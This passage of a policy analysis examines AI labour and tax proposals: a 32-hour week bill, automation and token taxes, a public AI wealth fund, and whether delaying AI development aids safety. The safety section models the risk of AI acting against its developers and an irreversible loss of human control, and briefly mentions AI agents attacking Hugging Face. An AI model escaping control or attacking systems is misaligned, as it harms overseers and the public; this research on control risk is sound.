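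The bill also protects pay, but its 2024 wording doesn't make clear what happens to the hourly rate of someone who keeps working 40 hours. An employer may not reduce a worker's "total workweek compensation rate" because of the change. A warehouse worker who earns $800 for 40 hours, at $20 an hour, must therefore still earn $800 for 32, which raises her rate to $25. If her rate also rises to $25 when she stays on 40 hours, the eight overtime hours cost $37.50 each and she earns $1,100. If the company can leave her rate at $20 by arguing that it hasn't cut it, those hours cost $30 each and she earns $880. Forty hours would then cost only $80 more than 32, giving the company a strong incentive to keep the longer week. Congress could prevent this by stating how employers must calculate the new rate.

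New employees would have less protection, because a company could hire someone at $20 an hour for 32 hours, or $640 a week, without reducing anyone's pay.

The bill would also require time and a half after eight hours in a day and double pay after twelve. Unless an exemption applied, a nurse who works three 12-hour shifts would get 12 hours of overtime in a 36-hour week. A company that offers four ten-hour days, a common kind of four-day week, would owe two hours of overtime each day.

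Many of the office workers most exposed to AI would gain nothing from the 32-hour bill, because it covers only employees who qualify for overtime. Only 8% of full-time salaried workers now qualify on the basis of salary alone, down from nearly 63% in 1975, according to Rep. Mark Takano and Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Restoring Overtime Pay Act of 2026* (2026). Others qualify because of the work they do, but managers and most professionals do not. The overtime act would raise the salary limit and expand or strengthen overtime rights for up to 29.3 million people. Without it, a 32-hour law would mainly shorten the week for hourly workers, many of whom do physical work that AI has so far changed little.

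### Whether AI has raised productivity enough

Researchers have measured productivity gains from AI of 25% or more on particular tasks, but much smaller ones for whole companies. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026) reviewed the research for a Senate committee. In experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, software developers with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks. At another company, 5,179 customer support agents resolved 14% more issues per hour with an AI tool. Law students who used newer tools in a 2026 trial were 50% to 130% more productive on five of six tasks.

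The best company-level estimate in Rinehart's review is that AI adoption raises output per worker by 4%, based on a 2026 study of more than 12,000 companies in Europe and the United States. The researchers used AI adoption among similar American companies to separate AI's effect on European companies from other causes. In Denmark, where two surveys covered 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, AI saved an average of 2.8% of working time and had no measurable effect on pay or employment.

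Estimates for the whole economy are more speculative. Economists working with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis asked American workers how much time the technology saved them and calculated in 2025 that AI might have raised national productivity by up to 1.3% since late 2022. People often misjudge such savings. In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

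| Who gained | Measured gain | Week that would produce the output of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 26% more tasks | 31.7 hours |
| Customer support agents | 14% more issues resolved per hour | 35.1 hours |
| Companies that adopted AI | 4% more output per worker | 38.5 hours |
| Danish workers | 2.8% of time saved | 38.9 hours |
| American economy | Up to 1.3% more output per hour | 39.5 hours |

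Productivity gains are smaller across a company than on individual tasks, partly because AI helps with only some of each job. If AI helps with half of a worker's hours, it must make the worker 67% more productive in those hours to free one day of a five-day week. If it helps with less than a fifth of the hours, it could not free a day even by doing that work instantly.

Most of these studies tested AI from 2023 to early 2025. Today's models are far more capable, so new trials would probably find larger gains, at least in programming. Companies also take years to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electric motors. Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College, estimated in 2026 that AI could allow 35 million Americans, 28% of the workforce, to move to a 32-hour week within a decade, Sataua reported. Even if she is right, the change would be slower than the bill's timetable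 and would leave out nearly three-quarters of workers.

In some jobs the employer pays for someone to be present. A hospital that needs one nurse on a ward at all times has 168 hours a week to fill, which takes 4.2 nurses at 40 hours each or 5.25 at 32. If weekly pay stays the same, the cost rises by 25%, and the hospital must find the extra nurses in a country that already has too few. Critics of Sanders's 2024 bill warned that employers would have to hire more workers or lose output, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill calling for U.S. to adopt 32-hour workweek*.

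### What happened when hours fell

Schor also helped run the largest study of four-day weeks, *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2025). It followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries, including the United States and Britain, for six months as they worked shorter weeks for the same pay. Beforehand, each organisation spent about eight weeks cutting unnecessary meetings and other wasted time. Employees then reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better health, while 285 employees at 12 organisations that kept their usual hours showed no comparable improvement.

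These results are good evidence that workers benefit, but weaker evidence that most employers could afford the change. The organisations volunteered, presumably because they expected a shorter week to suit them, and the employees rated their own well-being. Working time also fell by only about five hours a week on average, rather than the eight hours of a full day. To keep output constant, cutting the week from 40 hours to 35 requires a 14% gain in output per hour, compared with 25% for a cut to 32.

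The bill's supporters also cite revenue gains. Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*, a summary of the 2024 version, mentions an average rise of 35% among companies in an earlier pilot. The figure matches one from a 2022 British trial, whose organisers compared revenue with similar periods in earlier years, when the pandemic had disrupted business. Revenue rose by about 1.4% during the six months of the trial itself, so the companies did not suffer, but the 35% rise should not be credited to the shorter week.

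In April 2026, OpenAI suggested further pilots of a 32-hour week. These would be more informative if the organisers randomly chose which willing companies started first, then compared output and costs in addition to well-being. But companies could still stay out or return to 40 hours, which a law would not allow.

France cut the standard working week by law from 39 hours to 35, in 2000 for companies with more than 20 employees and in 2002 for smaller ones. Most workers kept their monthly pay, and the government cut payroll taxes to help employers. Official statisticians credited the policy with about 350,000 new jobs, though the tax cuts alone would have encouraged some hiring. Estevão and Sá, in *The 35-Hour Workweek in France* (2008), compared workers in large companies with those in small ones that did not yet have to change. They found no increase in total employment and more people leaving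 jobs at large companies.

Those results count against the idea that a shorter week automatically creates jobs. Baker correctly observes that 150 million 40-hour jobs contain as much work as 300 million 20-hour jobs, but employers will divide the work this way only if hourly labour costs do not rise too much.

An earlier French reform appears to have led to job losses. In 1982 the government cut the week from 40 hours to 39 and kept most workers' weekly pay the same, which raised the cost of each hour by about 2.6%. Crépon and Kramarz, in *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed 39* (2002), compared people who had worked 40 hours with similar people who already worked slightly less. They estimated that between 2% and 4% of the affected workers lost their jobs because of the change, and that minimum-wage workers were the most affected. The American bill would raise the cost of each hour by 25% and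 offers employers no tax cut to offset it. A company whose productivity had already risen that much could absorb the cost, but others would have to raise prices, accept lower profits or employ fewer people.

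## Sharing the gains through taxes and public ownership

Taxes and public ownership can share the gains with people who have no employer, such as a claims handler who has lost her job or a graduate who can't find work, because the government collects the money and decides who receives it. Bargaining, profit shares and shorter weeks help only people who still have an employer.

| Instrument | How it works | Proposed by |
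|---|---|---|
| Automation or robot tax | A company pays extra for machines or software that replace workers | Sanders's committee staff; Bill Gates |
| Token tax | A company pays a tax on the use of AI models | Khanna; Casar; Gates |
| Equal tax treatment | Congress changes the rates until a company has no tax reason to prefer software to staff | Khanna |
| Data dividend | Every American receives a yearly payment for the data they generate | Khanna |
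| Public wealth fund | The government holds shares and pays out part of the return | Sanders; OpenAI |
| Capital accounts | Each citizen owns an individual investment account | Amodei |

Khanna's proposals come from his Stanford speech. In their October 2025 report, Sanders's staff called for new excise taxes on automating technology and an end to full deductions for equipment, according to the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes on investment. OpenAI proposed its fund in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026). Sanders also counts Anthropic as a supporter of public wealth funds, but the company had only listed them among possible policies. Amodei mentioned universal capital accounts in his June essay without saying how they would work.

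### Whether the tax code favours machines

Khanna said at Stanford that companies pay "about zero tax on digital tools" but that when they hire someone, they and the employee together pay something like 30%. He credited the figures to Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist.

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) compares the effective tax rates on labour and capital, meaning the share of the extra income from hiring or investing that goes to tax. Brookings, which published the final paper, puts the rate on labour above 28.5%. The Tax Foundation reports the paper's long-run rate on labour as 25%, and its rate on equipment, software and buildings as 15% in the 1990s and about 5% more recently.

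The low rate on equipment comes mainly from depreciation rules, which determine when a company may deduct the cost of a machine from its taxable profit. Suppose a machine costs $100,000, brings in $110,000 a year later and is then worthless. Without tax, the company earns 10%. With a 21% corporate tax, its return depends on how much of the cost it can deduct immediately.

| Share deducted at once | Return after tax | Effective tax rate |
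|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 21% |
| 40% | 8.6% | 14% |
| 100% | 10% | 0% |

In the last case, the government in effect pays 21% of the cost and takes 21% of the proceeds, so the tax leaves the company's return unchanged. Before Congress passed its 2025 budget act, companies could immediately deduct only 40% of such costs that year. The act restored the full deduction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). Khanna's "about zero" is therefore fair for new equipment, and the rate can fall below zero for a company that borrows to buy it, because the company may also deduct the interest.

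But companies deduct wages immediately too. The gap arises because workers and employers also pay payroll tax, and workers pay income tax, but shareholders often pay tax on their gains years later or never. Both sides can therefore claim to want neutrality. The Tax Foundation wants companies to deduct every cost immediately, while the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning group, wants slower deductions for AI to bring the total tax on it closer to that on labour, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

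Acemoglu and his co-authors argue that taxing labor more heavily than capital leads companies to automate even when it wastes resources. Suppose a task costs an employer $100 when a person does it, of which $25 is tax, and $95 when software does it. The employer saves $5 by switching. If the worker then stays unemployed, society has spent $95 on software for a task the worker would have done for $75. In the final version of their paper, they estimate that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best possible rates would raise employment by 4.02%, roughly six million jobs today. They recommend a separate automation tax only if Congress cannot make that change.

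*Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis and colleagues, 2021) found that American manufacturers that gained more from faster tax deductions for equipment between 1997 and 2011 bought more equipment and also hired more people than those that gained less, though wages did not rise. The Tax Foundation cites this research in defence of the deductions. It is good evidence against the idea that cheaper machines always reduce employment, but AI agents, unlike the machines of that period, may not need operators.

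### The economics of a robot tax

In standard economic theory, a government with enough freedom to tax incomes and consumption should not tax the inputs companies use in production, as Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971. A robot tax makes some companies choose a more expensive way of working, which leaves less output to share. The government could raise the same money by taxing what people earn or buy, without pushing companies toward more expensive methods.

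Albrecht applies this reasoning to AI in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. He also cites a 1980s result by Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd, who found that the best long-run tax on capital is zero because investors respond to a tax by building less, which lowers wages. But Straub and Werning showed in 2020 that this result fails under some of Chamley and Judd's own assumptions.

The case for a robot tax rests on governments' inability to compensate only the people robots harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, model an economy where robots replace routine workers and the tax office can see a person's income but not whether their work is routine. A robot tax helps routine workers indirectly by keeping up demand for their work. In the main version of the model, the best tax starts at around 5% and falls to zero over about three decades. Older routine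 workers cannot easily change occupation, but young people can choose a different one, so the reason for the tax disappears as the older workers retire.

Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, reach a similar figure with a different method. They derive a formula for the tax from measured effects of industrial robots on American wages, and estimate that it should be between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. They also find that the tax may need to fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows. The right tax depends on how much one more robot widens the wage gap, and that effect can shrink when many robots are already in use.

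Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, use a model built for AI and find that a government should start taxing AI when office workers begin to consider moving to manual jobs, which may happen only once AI can replace people across most mental work. Under this approach, Congress would introduce the tax later, whereas Guerreiro and his co-authors would start early and phase it out. The percentages in the robot studies are a poor guide to AI, because a factory robot replaces a few kinds of worker and a frontier model could replace many.

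Governments may also need new taxes because they now depend on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, argue that AI able to do nearly all valuable work would erode the two main sources of tax revenue, labour income and people's consumption. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* cites a worst-case estimate by the Windfall Trust that rich countries could lose 15% of their tax revenue. ITIF, a think tank that supports the technology industry, replies that labour's share of income would have to fall sharply for many years before this happened, since growth enlarges the whole economy. These arguments support designing new taxes now, but not necessarily collecting them yet.

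### Casar's token tax

On 6 August 2026 Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the House with two other Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. An AI company would pay either 2% of the value of the tokens its models process or 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates, whichever is more. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that these rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less and increase as it rises above that level. The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would pay for jobs in fields such as child care, elder care and house building.

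Casar wrote in The American Prospect that he wants the tax "both to slow down job loss and to fund a jobs program". At its starting rates, it would hardly slow job loss. In the earlier example, settling an insurance claim costs 10 cents with an AI system and $22.50 with a person. A 3% tax would add three-tenths of a cent to the AI system's cost. The rate would have to be 22,400% to remove the insurer's whole saving.

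The 3% tax on AI sales would do more to fund the jobs programme, though not enough for a crisis. Every $100 billion of taxable sales would raise $3 billion, enough for 50,000 jobs at $60,000 each. One percentage point of unemployment is about 1.7 million people, and hiring all of them would cost about $100 billion a year. Raising that much at 3% would require some $3.4 trillion of taxable AI sales. The rising rate is meant to close part of the gap between revenue and cost.

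Some people in the industry would accept such a tax. Amodei has suggested that the government take 3% of the revenue from model use and redistribute it, and called this a "reasonable solution" though it was against his interest. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said that his company would be willing to pay 10%, Osmonbekov reported.

In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood recommend limiting the tax to final services and sparing productive investment. A family that pays for a chatbot to plan a holiday is consuming the service, but an insurer that pays for the same chatbot to settle claims is using it as an input. Europe's value added tax makes this distinction by refunding the tax to business buyers. A refund under Casar's bill would follow Korinek and Lockwood's recommendation, but it would exempt the companies that use AI to replace staff.

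Other Democrats would tax data centres instead. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon has proposed taxing their operators' gross receipts and ending the operators' immediate deductions. Representative Andrea Salinas, also from Oregon, would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour at sites above one megawatt, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy. That is about $5 per American. Delaying deductions raises even less in the long run, because companies eventually deduct the same cost.

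### Sanders's plan to own half of the AI companies

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the wealth from AI belongs to everyone because large AI companies trained their models on humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the Senate on 18 June 2026.

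One proposal would tax each large AI company in shares instead of cash. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to a public fund, which would then own half the company. Nobody would have to sell anything, but each existing share would represent half as much of the company. The tax would apply to any company with annual receipts above $200 million from AI data centres, AI chips and related hardware, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations.

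The bill's definitions cover companies well beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. A manufacturer that sold $300 million of self-driving tractors a year would probably be in the robotics business as the bill defines it. It would have 90 days to split that business off from its ordinary tractor business, and would then owe half of the new company. Google would have the same 90 days to separate its AI from its search engine, which now depends on AI. By comparison, the government's breakup of the telephone company AT&T took two years.

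Sanders's office calls the tax "one-time", but the text also applies it to shares a company issues later, including those it gives to employees. Suppose a company worth $1 billion, half owned by the fund, raises $100 million from investors. It must issue the fund as many new shares as the investors get. The company is now worth $1.1 billion and the fund's half is worth $550 million, so $50 million of the investors' money has gone to the fund. Few people would invest on those terms unless existing shareholders sold them shares very cheaply, so AI companies would probably borrow instead or grow more slowly.

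The president would appoint a seven-member commission from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the commission would vote the shares and choose directors. Those directors would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when this went against the company's financial interest, and shareholders could not sue them for it. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that giving directors the same goals at every company would lead rivals to behave alike. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce that ban.

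Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share the senator's aims but fear that a government that owned shares in AI companies would favour them. They would raise the money with an energy or token tax instead, and gain influence by building public AI models that private ones have to match. Their example is Apertus, a model built by Swiss public institutions. They concede that it does not seriously compete with the best commercial models, which limits how much pressure it can put on them.

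In a June 2026 survey, about seven in ten Americans said the government should require AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026). Yet Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced his bill, Fortune (2026) reported. Altman offered 5% of OpenAI's shares, a tenth of what Sanders wants, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (dpa-AFX, 2026).

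### What a public stake would pay each person

The yearly dividend per person is the public's share of the companies times their value times the payout rate, divided by the population. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) assumes a $7 trillion fund and a 5% payout. If the fund holds half of the companies, they must be worth $14 trillion. The other rows below use round values for comparison and a population of 340 million.

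| Public stake | Value of stake | Paid out each year at 5% | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of companies worth $14 trillion | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| The same, after share prices halve | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $515 |
| 50% of two companies worth $1 trillion each | $1 trillion | $50 billion | $147 |
| 5% of one company worth $1 trillion | $50 billion | $2.5 billion | $7 |

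The promise of more than $1,000 depends on including chipmakers and the AI businesses of the largest technology companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic alone would provide far less.

Raising the cash for these payments would be difficult because the bill says they must not require the fund to sell shares, and fast-growing AI companies pay small dividends or none. If dividends averaged 0.5% of share value, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 per person. The commission could use its votes to demand higher dividends. But private shareholders own the other half of the shares and would receive the same amount, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to give the fund $350 billion. For comparison, Goldman Sachs expected a few of the largest companies to invest $581 billion in 2026, according to the Tax Foundation. Congress could let the fund sell shares gradually,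 but the fund would then give up some control.

Sanders says taxpayers would lose nothing in a crash because the government would not have paid for the shares. They would lose no money on the purchase, but families that relied on the dividend would lose income. Norway reduces this risk by spreading its oil fund over thousands of companies in many countries, while Sanders's fund would hold shares in only one industry.

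Capital accounts give people a share of ownership rather than a share of income. The 2025 budget act created Trump Accounts, in which the government deposits $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favours adding AI shares to them, according to Fortune. At 7% a year, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in 18 years. A later Congress could not easily redirect a child's account, but a 50-year-old who loses her job next year would get nothing unless the accounts also covered adults.

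A data dividend would pay adults immediately, and Khanna wants it to cover data that people generate for businesses and for public uses such as traffic management. He has not said how to price the data. One person's messages make almost no difference to a model trained on trillions of words, so paying people for what their own data adds would give each of them very little. Paying everyone equally is more practical, but a tax or a fund would have to finance the dividend. People's data would then justify the payments but not determine their size.

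### Evidence from Alaska

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The fund is now worth $91 billion. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,702 in 2024, according to the findings in Sanders's bill. It fell to $1,000 in 2025 and is $1,200 for 2026. The amount varies partly because legislators decide how to divide the fund's money between dividends and the state budget.

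Economists have used the dividend to test whether people stop working when they receive unconditional cash. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states with the same employment trends before 1982. It found no effect on total employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Some people apparently cut their hours, but residents also spent the money locally, which created jobs. Employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers, such as shops, than in those that sell elsewhere.

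This is fairly strong evidence that a dividend of about $1,000 would not discourage work, but weak evidence about the effect of an income large enough to live on. A $1,029 payment is about 1% of the insurer's yearly spending on a full-time claims handler at $45 an hour. A national dividend might create fewer jobs than Alaska's, because it would partly move money from American shareholders to other Americans instead of bringing it in from outside.

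### Definitions, relocation and who pays

To tax displacement, officials have to know what would have happened without AI. If an insurer buys AI and does not replace two claims handlers who retire, it may have automated their jobs or lost customers. Casar's bill raises this problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that uses one pays the tax if it does so to cut workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, but a company can always say it had another reason.

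Tokens are easier to count but are a poor measure of value. The AI Daily Brief summarises objections by David Friedman, who points out that a million tokens may produce spam or expert legal analysis, and that the same text takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English. Taxing the price of tokens avoids most of these problems. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, defines the tax as a percentage of the bill, so a 10% rate adds 10 cents to a dollar's worth of tokens. But free services and models that a company runs for itself have no bill, so taxing them would require an estimated price.

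Companies could also move abroad. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute warns that blocking data centres would send jobs and tax revenue overseas, although he would abolish their subsidies and expects companies to build them anyway. *Position* proposes collecting the tax where customers use the tokens, so an American insurer would owe the same amount on a model hosted in Canada. Sanders's bill instead treats a company that moves its headquarters abroad as American if its old shareholders still own more than half of it, or if its managers and enough of its business remain in the United States. Neither rule would stop an entrepreneur from founding a new laboratory in London. The token tax would apply only to that laboratory's American sales, and Sanders's relocation rule would not apply to it.

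The company that pays a tax does not necessarily bear its cost. If AI companies raise prices by the amount of a token tax, employers and their customers pay it. If the tax leads investors to build fewer data centres, workers may bear the cost through lower wages. Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* cites a review suggesting that 1% more capital per worker raises wages by about 3%. Textbook models imply only about a third of a percent, and the review's estimate comes from a time when new equipment mostly helped people work. If AI replaces workers instead, less investment in it could raise some wages.

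A tax on unusually high profits is most likely to fall on investors, because a company that earns far more than it needs to justify an investment will still invest after paying the tax. The Tax Foundation prefers taxing profits to changing deductions, and the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy would also tax gains in share value before the owners die and pass the shares on. Unless investors expect Congress to repeat it, a levy on existing shares works in much the same way, because nobody can undo past investment to avoid it. Sanders could keep this advantage and avoid much of the harm to new investment by deleting the clause that taxes shares issued later.

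## Whether extra time makes AI safer and adjustment easier

Governments can tax AI companies or own shares in them however fast AI develops. The case for slowing down also depends on extra time making AI safer or helping workers adjust. Each of these two arguments rests on three premises.

For safety:

1. AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.
2. Research can make it safer, but the research takes time.
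3. Laboratories would use a delay to do that research.

For work:

1. AI displaces workers.
2. It displaces them faster than they can retrain and employers can create new jobs.
3. The same amount of change costs workers less when it happens more slowly.

Few people dispute that more capable models can do more harm, especially since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It is much less certain that safety research works, or that AI labs would do more of it during a delay.

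### A model of safety research

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how effective safety research must be for a limited delay to keep the risk low. The paper models a laboratory that divides its compute among customers, capability research, which produces stronger models, and safety research, which produces knowledge that makes the current model and all later ones less dangerous.

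The danger is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and it has two sources. "State hazard" comes from operating a model, and it builds up over time because each month of use gives the model another chance to act against its developers' intentions. "Step hazard" comes from advancing to a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows, and it depends on the size of the advance, not on how long the advance takes.

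Suppose a laboratory makes ten advances, each with a step danger of 1%, and its models carry an operating danger of 0.5% a month. If it makes the advances in ten months, the total danger is roughly 15%, with 10 points from the advances and 5 from operation. If it takes 20 months, the total rises to about 20%, because its models are in use for twice as long. Slowing down reduces the danger only if the laboratory uses the extra time to learn how to lower it. If research halved both kinds of danger, the total over 20 months would be about 10%.

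Gan then asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the risk in any month and a deadline for each new level of capability. The deadline is meant to keep a rival from taking the lead. His scenario starts with AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top experts at almost all mental work. This takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, so the laboratory has at most 30 months.

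Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the laboratory would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If it devotes all its compute to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the total is about 17 months, which fits within the 30-month limit. But if research is only half as productive as assumed, the total rises to 34 months, and no policy can meet both the ceiling and the time limit. Meeting both requires at least 57% of the assumed productivity.

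Seventeen months of full effort would leave no compute for building stronger models, so Gan also describes a plan that combines safety research with development. The laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety while its compute quadruples. It can then follow its original development path a year late, using an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. The laboratory keeps both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe over the whole period is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. A data centre moratorium would make the plan harder to carry out because the laboratory's compute would not quadruple during the first year.

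These results are less precise than they look because their inputs are judgements. Gan takes the main ones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed several ways to pace AI. The group puts the risk at 75% if AI is developed at full speed, and at about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan infers the productivity of safety research from the difference between those two guesses. If the group had guessed 60% instead of 40%, meeting the same ceiling would take more than 31 months of safety research under his equations, and the regulator could not keep both promises.

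Other forecasters think the overall danger is much lower. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%, and in 2022 Samotsvety Forecasting put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, and it cannot be calculated from the model. The model shows that a regulator needs some evidence of that effect before promising both a low risk and a short delay.

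### What a monthly limit adds up to

The AI Futures Project gives 1% per company per month as an example of a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99^12). With three companies at the limit, the combined risk for the year would be about 30%.

Gan's ceiling is looser, at nearly 5% a month for three companies together. If the companies stayed at that ceiling for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77%, slightly more than at full speed. In his simulations the total is far lower, because the companies spend most of the period well below the ceiling. A legislator who cares about the total would do better to set a risk budget for the whole period.

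### If research fails or the time goes unused

If safety research turns out to be unproductive, a slowdown can do harm. Gan calculated how three rules, each delaying development by up to a year, would affect the 75% risk if safety research achieved nothing.

| Rule | Change in the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| A 12-month pause at the start | 4.7 points lower |
| Capability research limited to 7.7% of compute instead of 50% | 5.4 points higher |
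| Researchers may use only models that are 21 months old | 16.8 points higher |

The two limits on research raise the risk because the laboratory operates dangerous models for longer on its way to the final one. The pause lowers the risk because the laboratory waits with a fairly safe model while its compute grows, then passes quickly through the levels at which models are dangerous to operate. That benefit could disappear if hurried advances are more dangerous than slow ones. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the laboratory is then waiting with a dangerous model. All three results generously assume that the danger ends once the laboratory reaches the final level.

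Even if safety research works, laboratories may not use a delay for it. A laboratory barred from training stronger models could use its spare chips to serve customers. Gan assumes that safety knowledge would then grow at half its usual speed, since developers still learn something from the models they run. If the laboratory moved the chips to safety research instead, knowledge would grow at more than twice the usual speed. The same pause can therefore produce over four times as much protection if the chips go to safety research rather than to serving customers.

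A rule on how laboratories use their chips would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips and distinguish training from serving customers, but they would find it harder to separate safety research from capability research. A better understanding of how a model reasons, for example, can help make it both safer and more capable.

There is little direct evidence of what laboratories would do with a long delay. The data centre moratorium bill does not require them to do safety research. Anthropic's 14-day wait is better designed in this respect, because it reserves the new model for safety and security work.

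The best time for a delay depends on how research productivity changes. In Gan's main scenario, three-quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months, so an early pause protects against nearly all of it. But Amodei thinks safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than with earlier ones. If productivity tripled over the period and half of the early knowledge no longer applied to the final models, the best pause would start at about month 9. It would cut the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause, which is a small gain from waiting given the danger of starting too late.

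### Slow adoption while society learns

Extra time could help even if safety research fails, because people also learn about a technology by observing its effects. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that raises growth but might cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some industries cannot switch back.

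In their numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous at the start. If there is a disaster, it takes 20 years on average to appear. Each year without one therefore lowers the chance, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. They assume that half of the industries using the technology could not abandon it, and that the yearly damage would be one to five times an industry's output.

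Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. The more capable technology is adopted more slowly because, in this model, it also does more damage, and a short delay sacrifices little when the benefits continue to grow far into the future. If the damage is smaller than the benefit, the result reverses, and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

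Without regulation, companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or banning it in the riskiest industries until it has a good record.

This argument supports limits on how employers use AI more than limits on how laboratories train it, because the technology in the model keeps improving while industries wait. It is a better case for laws that reserve some medical or legal tasks for people than for a halt to data centres. It also assumes that society learns about the technology at the same rate no matter how few industries use it. If people discover AI's faults mainly by using it, slow adoption also delays those discoveries, and people would learn more from a trial in a few industries than from a general delay.

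### When slower automation helps workers

Slower automation helps workers if it gives them time to move into other jobs. If AI eliminates a million jobs, and retraining schemes and growing companies can together place 200,000 people a year, placing everyone who lost a job would take five years.

| Time over which the jobs disappear | Most people waiting at once | Average time out of work |
|---|---|---|
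| 2 years | 600,000 | 18 months |
| 4 years | 200,000 | 6 months |
| 5 years | None | None |

The number of lost jobs is the same in each row, and only the pace differs. But the example assumes there are new jobs to move to. If AI takes those too, a slower pace only postpones the loss, though people still earn wages in the meantime.

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows that slowing automation can benefit the economy as a whole, even if the government does not care about equality. Beraja and Zorzi assume that displaced workers need time to change occupation and cannot borrow much against their future pay.

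A claims handler who loses her job to automation might earn little for two years while she retrains, then recover most of her former income. She would give up $1.50 of that later income for $1 now, but no bank will lend to her on those terms. The insurer that employed her can borrow cheaply, so it values $1 now only slightly more than $1 in two years. When it decides how fast to automate, it ignores her greater need for money during those two years. Slower automation keeps up the pay of workers like her when they need it most, but slightly lowers later output.

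Beraja and Zorzi fitted a detailed version of this model to American data, including wages since 1980. In it, automation takes 16 years to reach its halfway point without intervention and 22 years under the best policy. Under that policy, the government taxes investment in automation at about 5% at first and 7% after a decade, then lowers the tax to almost nothing by year 25. Workers in automated jobs gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%.

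Overall, the gain is worth 0.20% of consumption, or $100 a year for someone who spends $50,000. The 2022 working paper version of *Inefficient Automation* estimated it at 4%, so the size of the gain is much less certain than its existence.

The reason for slowing automation disappears if the government gives displaced workers enough money to get through the transition. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that it would have to pay the average affected worker about $20,000 to match the benefit of a tax on automation. The total would be far more than the United States now budgets for people who lose their jobs to trade. They also note that programmes to retrain workers and find them jobs often have mixed results. According to Brookings, Bill Gates suggested a robot tax almost a decade ago both to slow automation and to pay for retraining.

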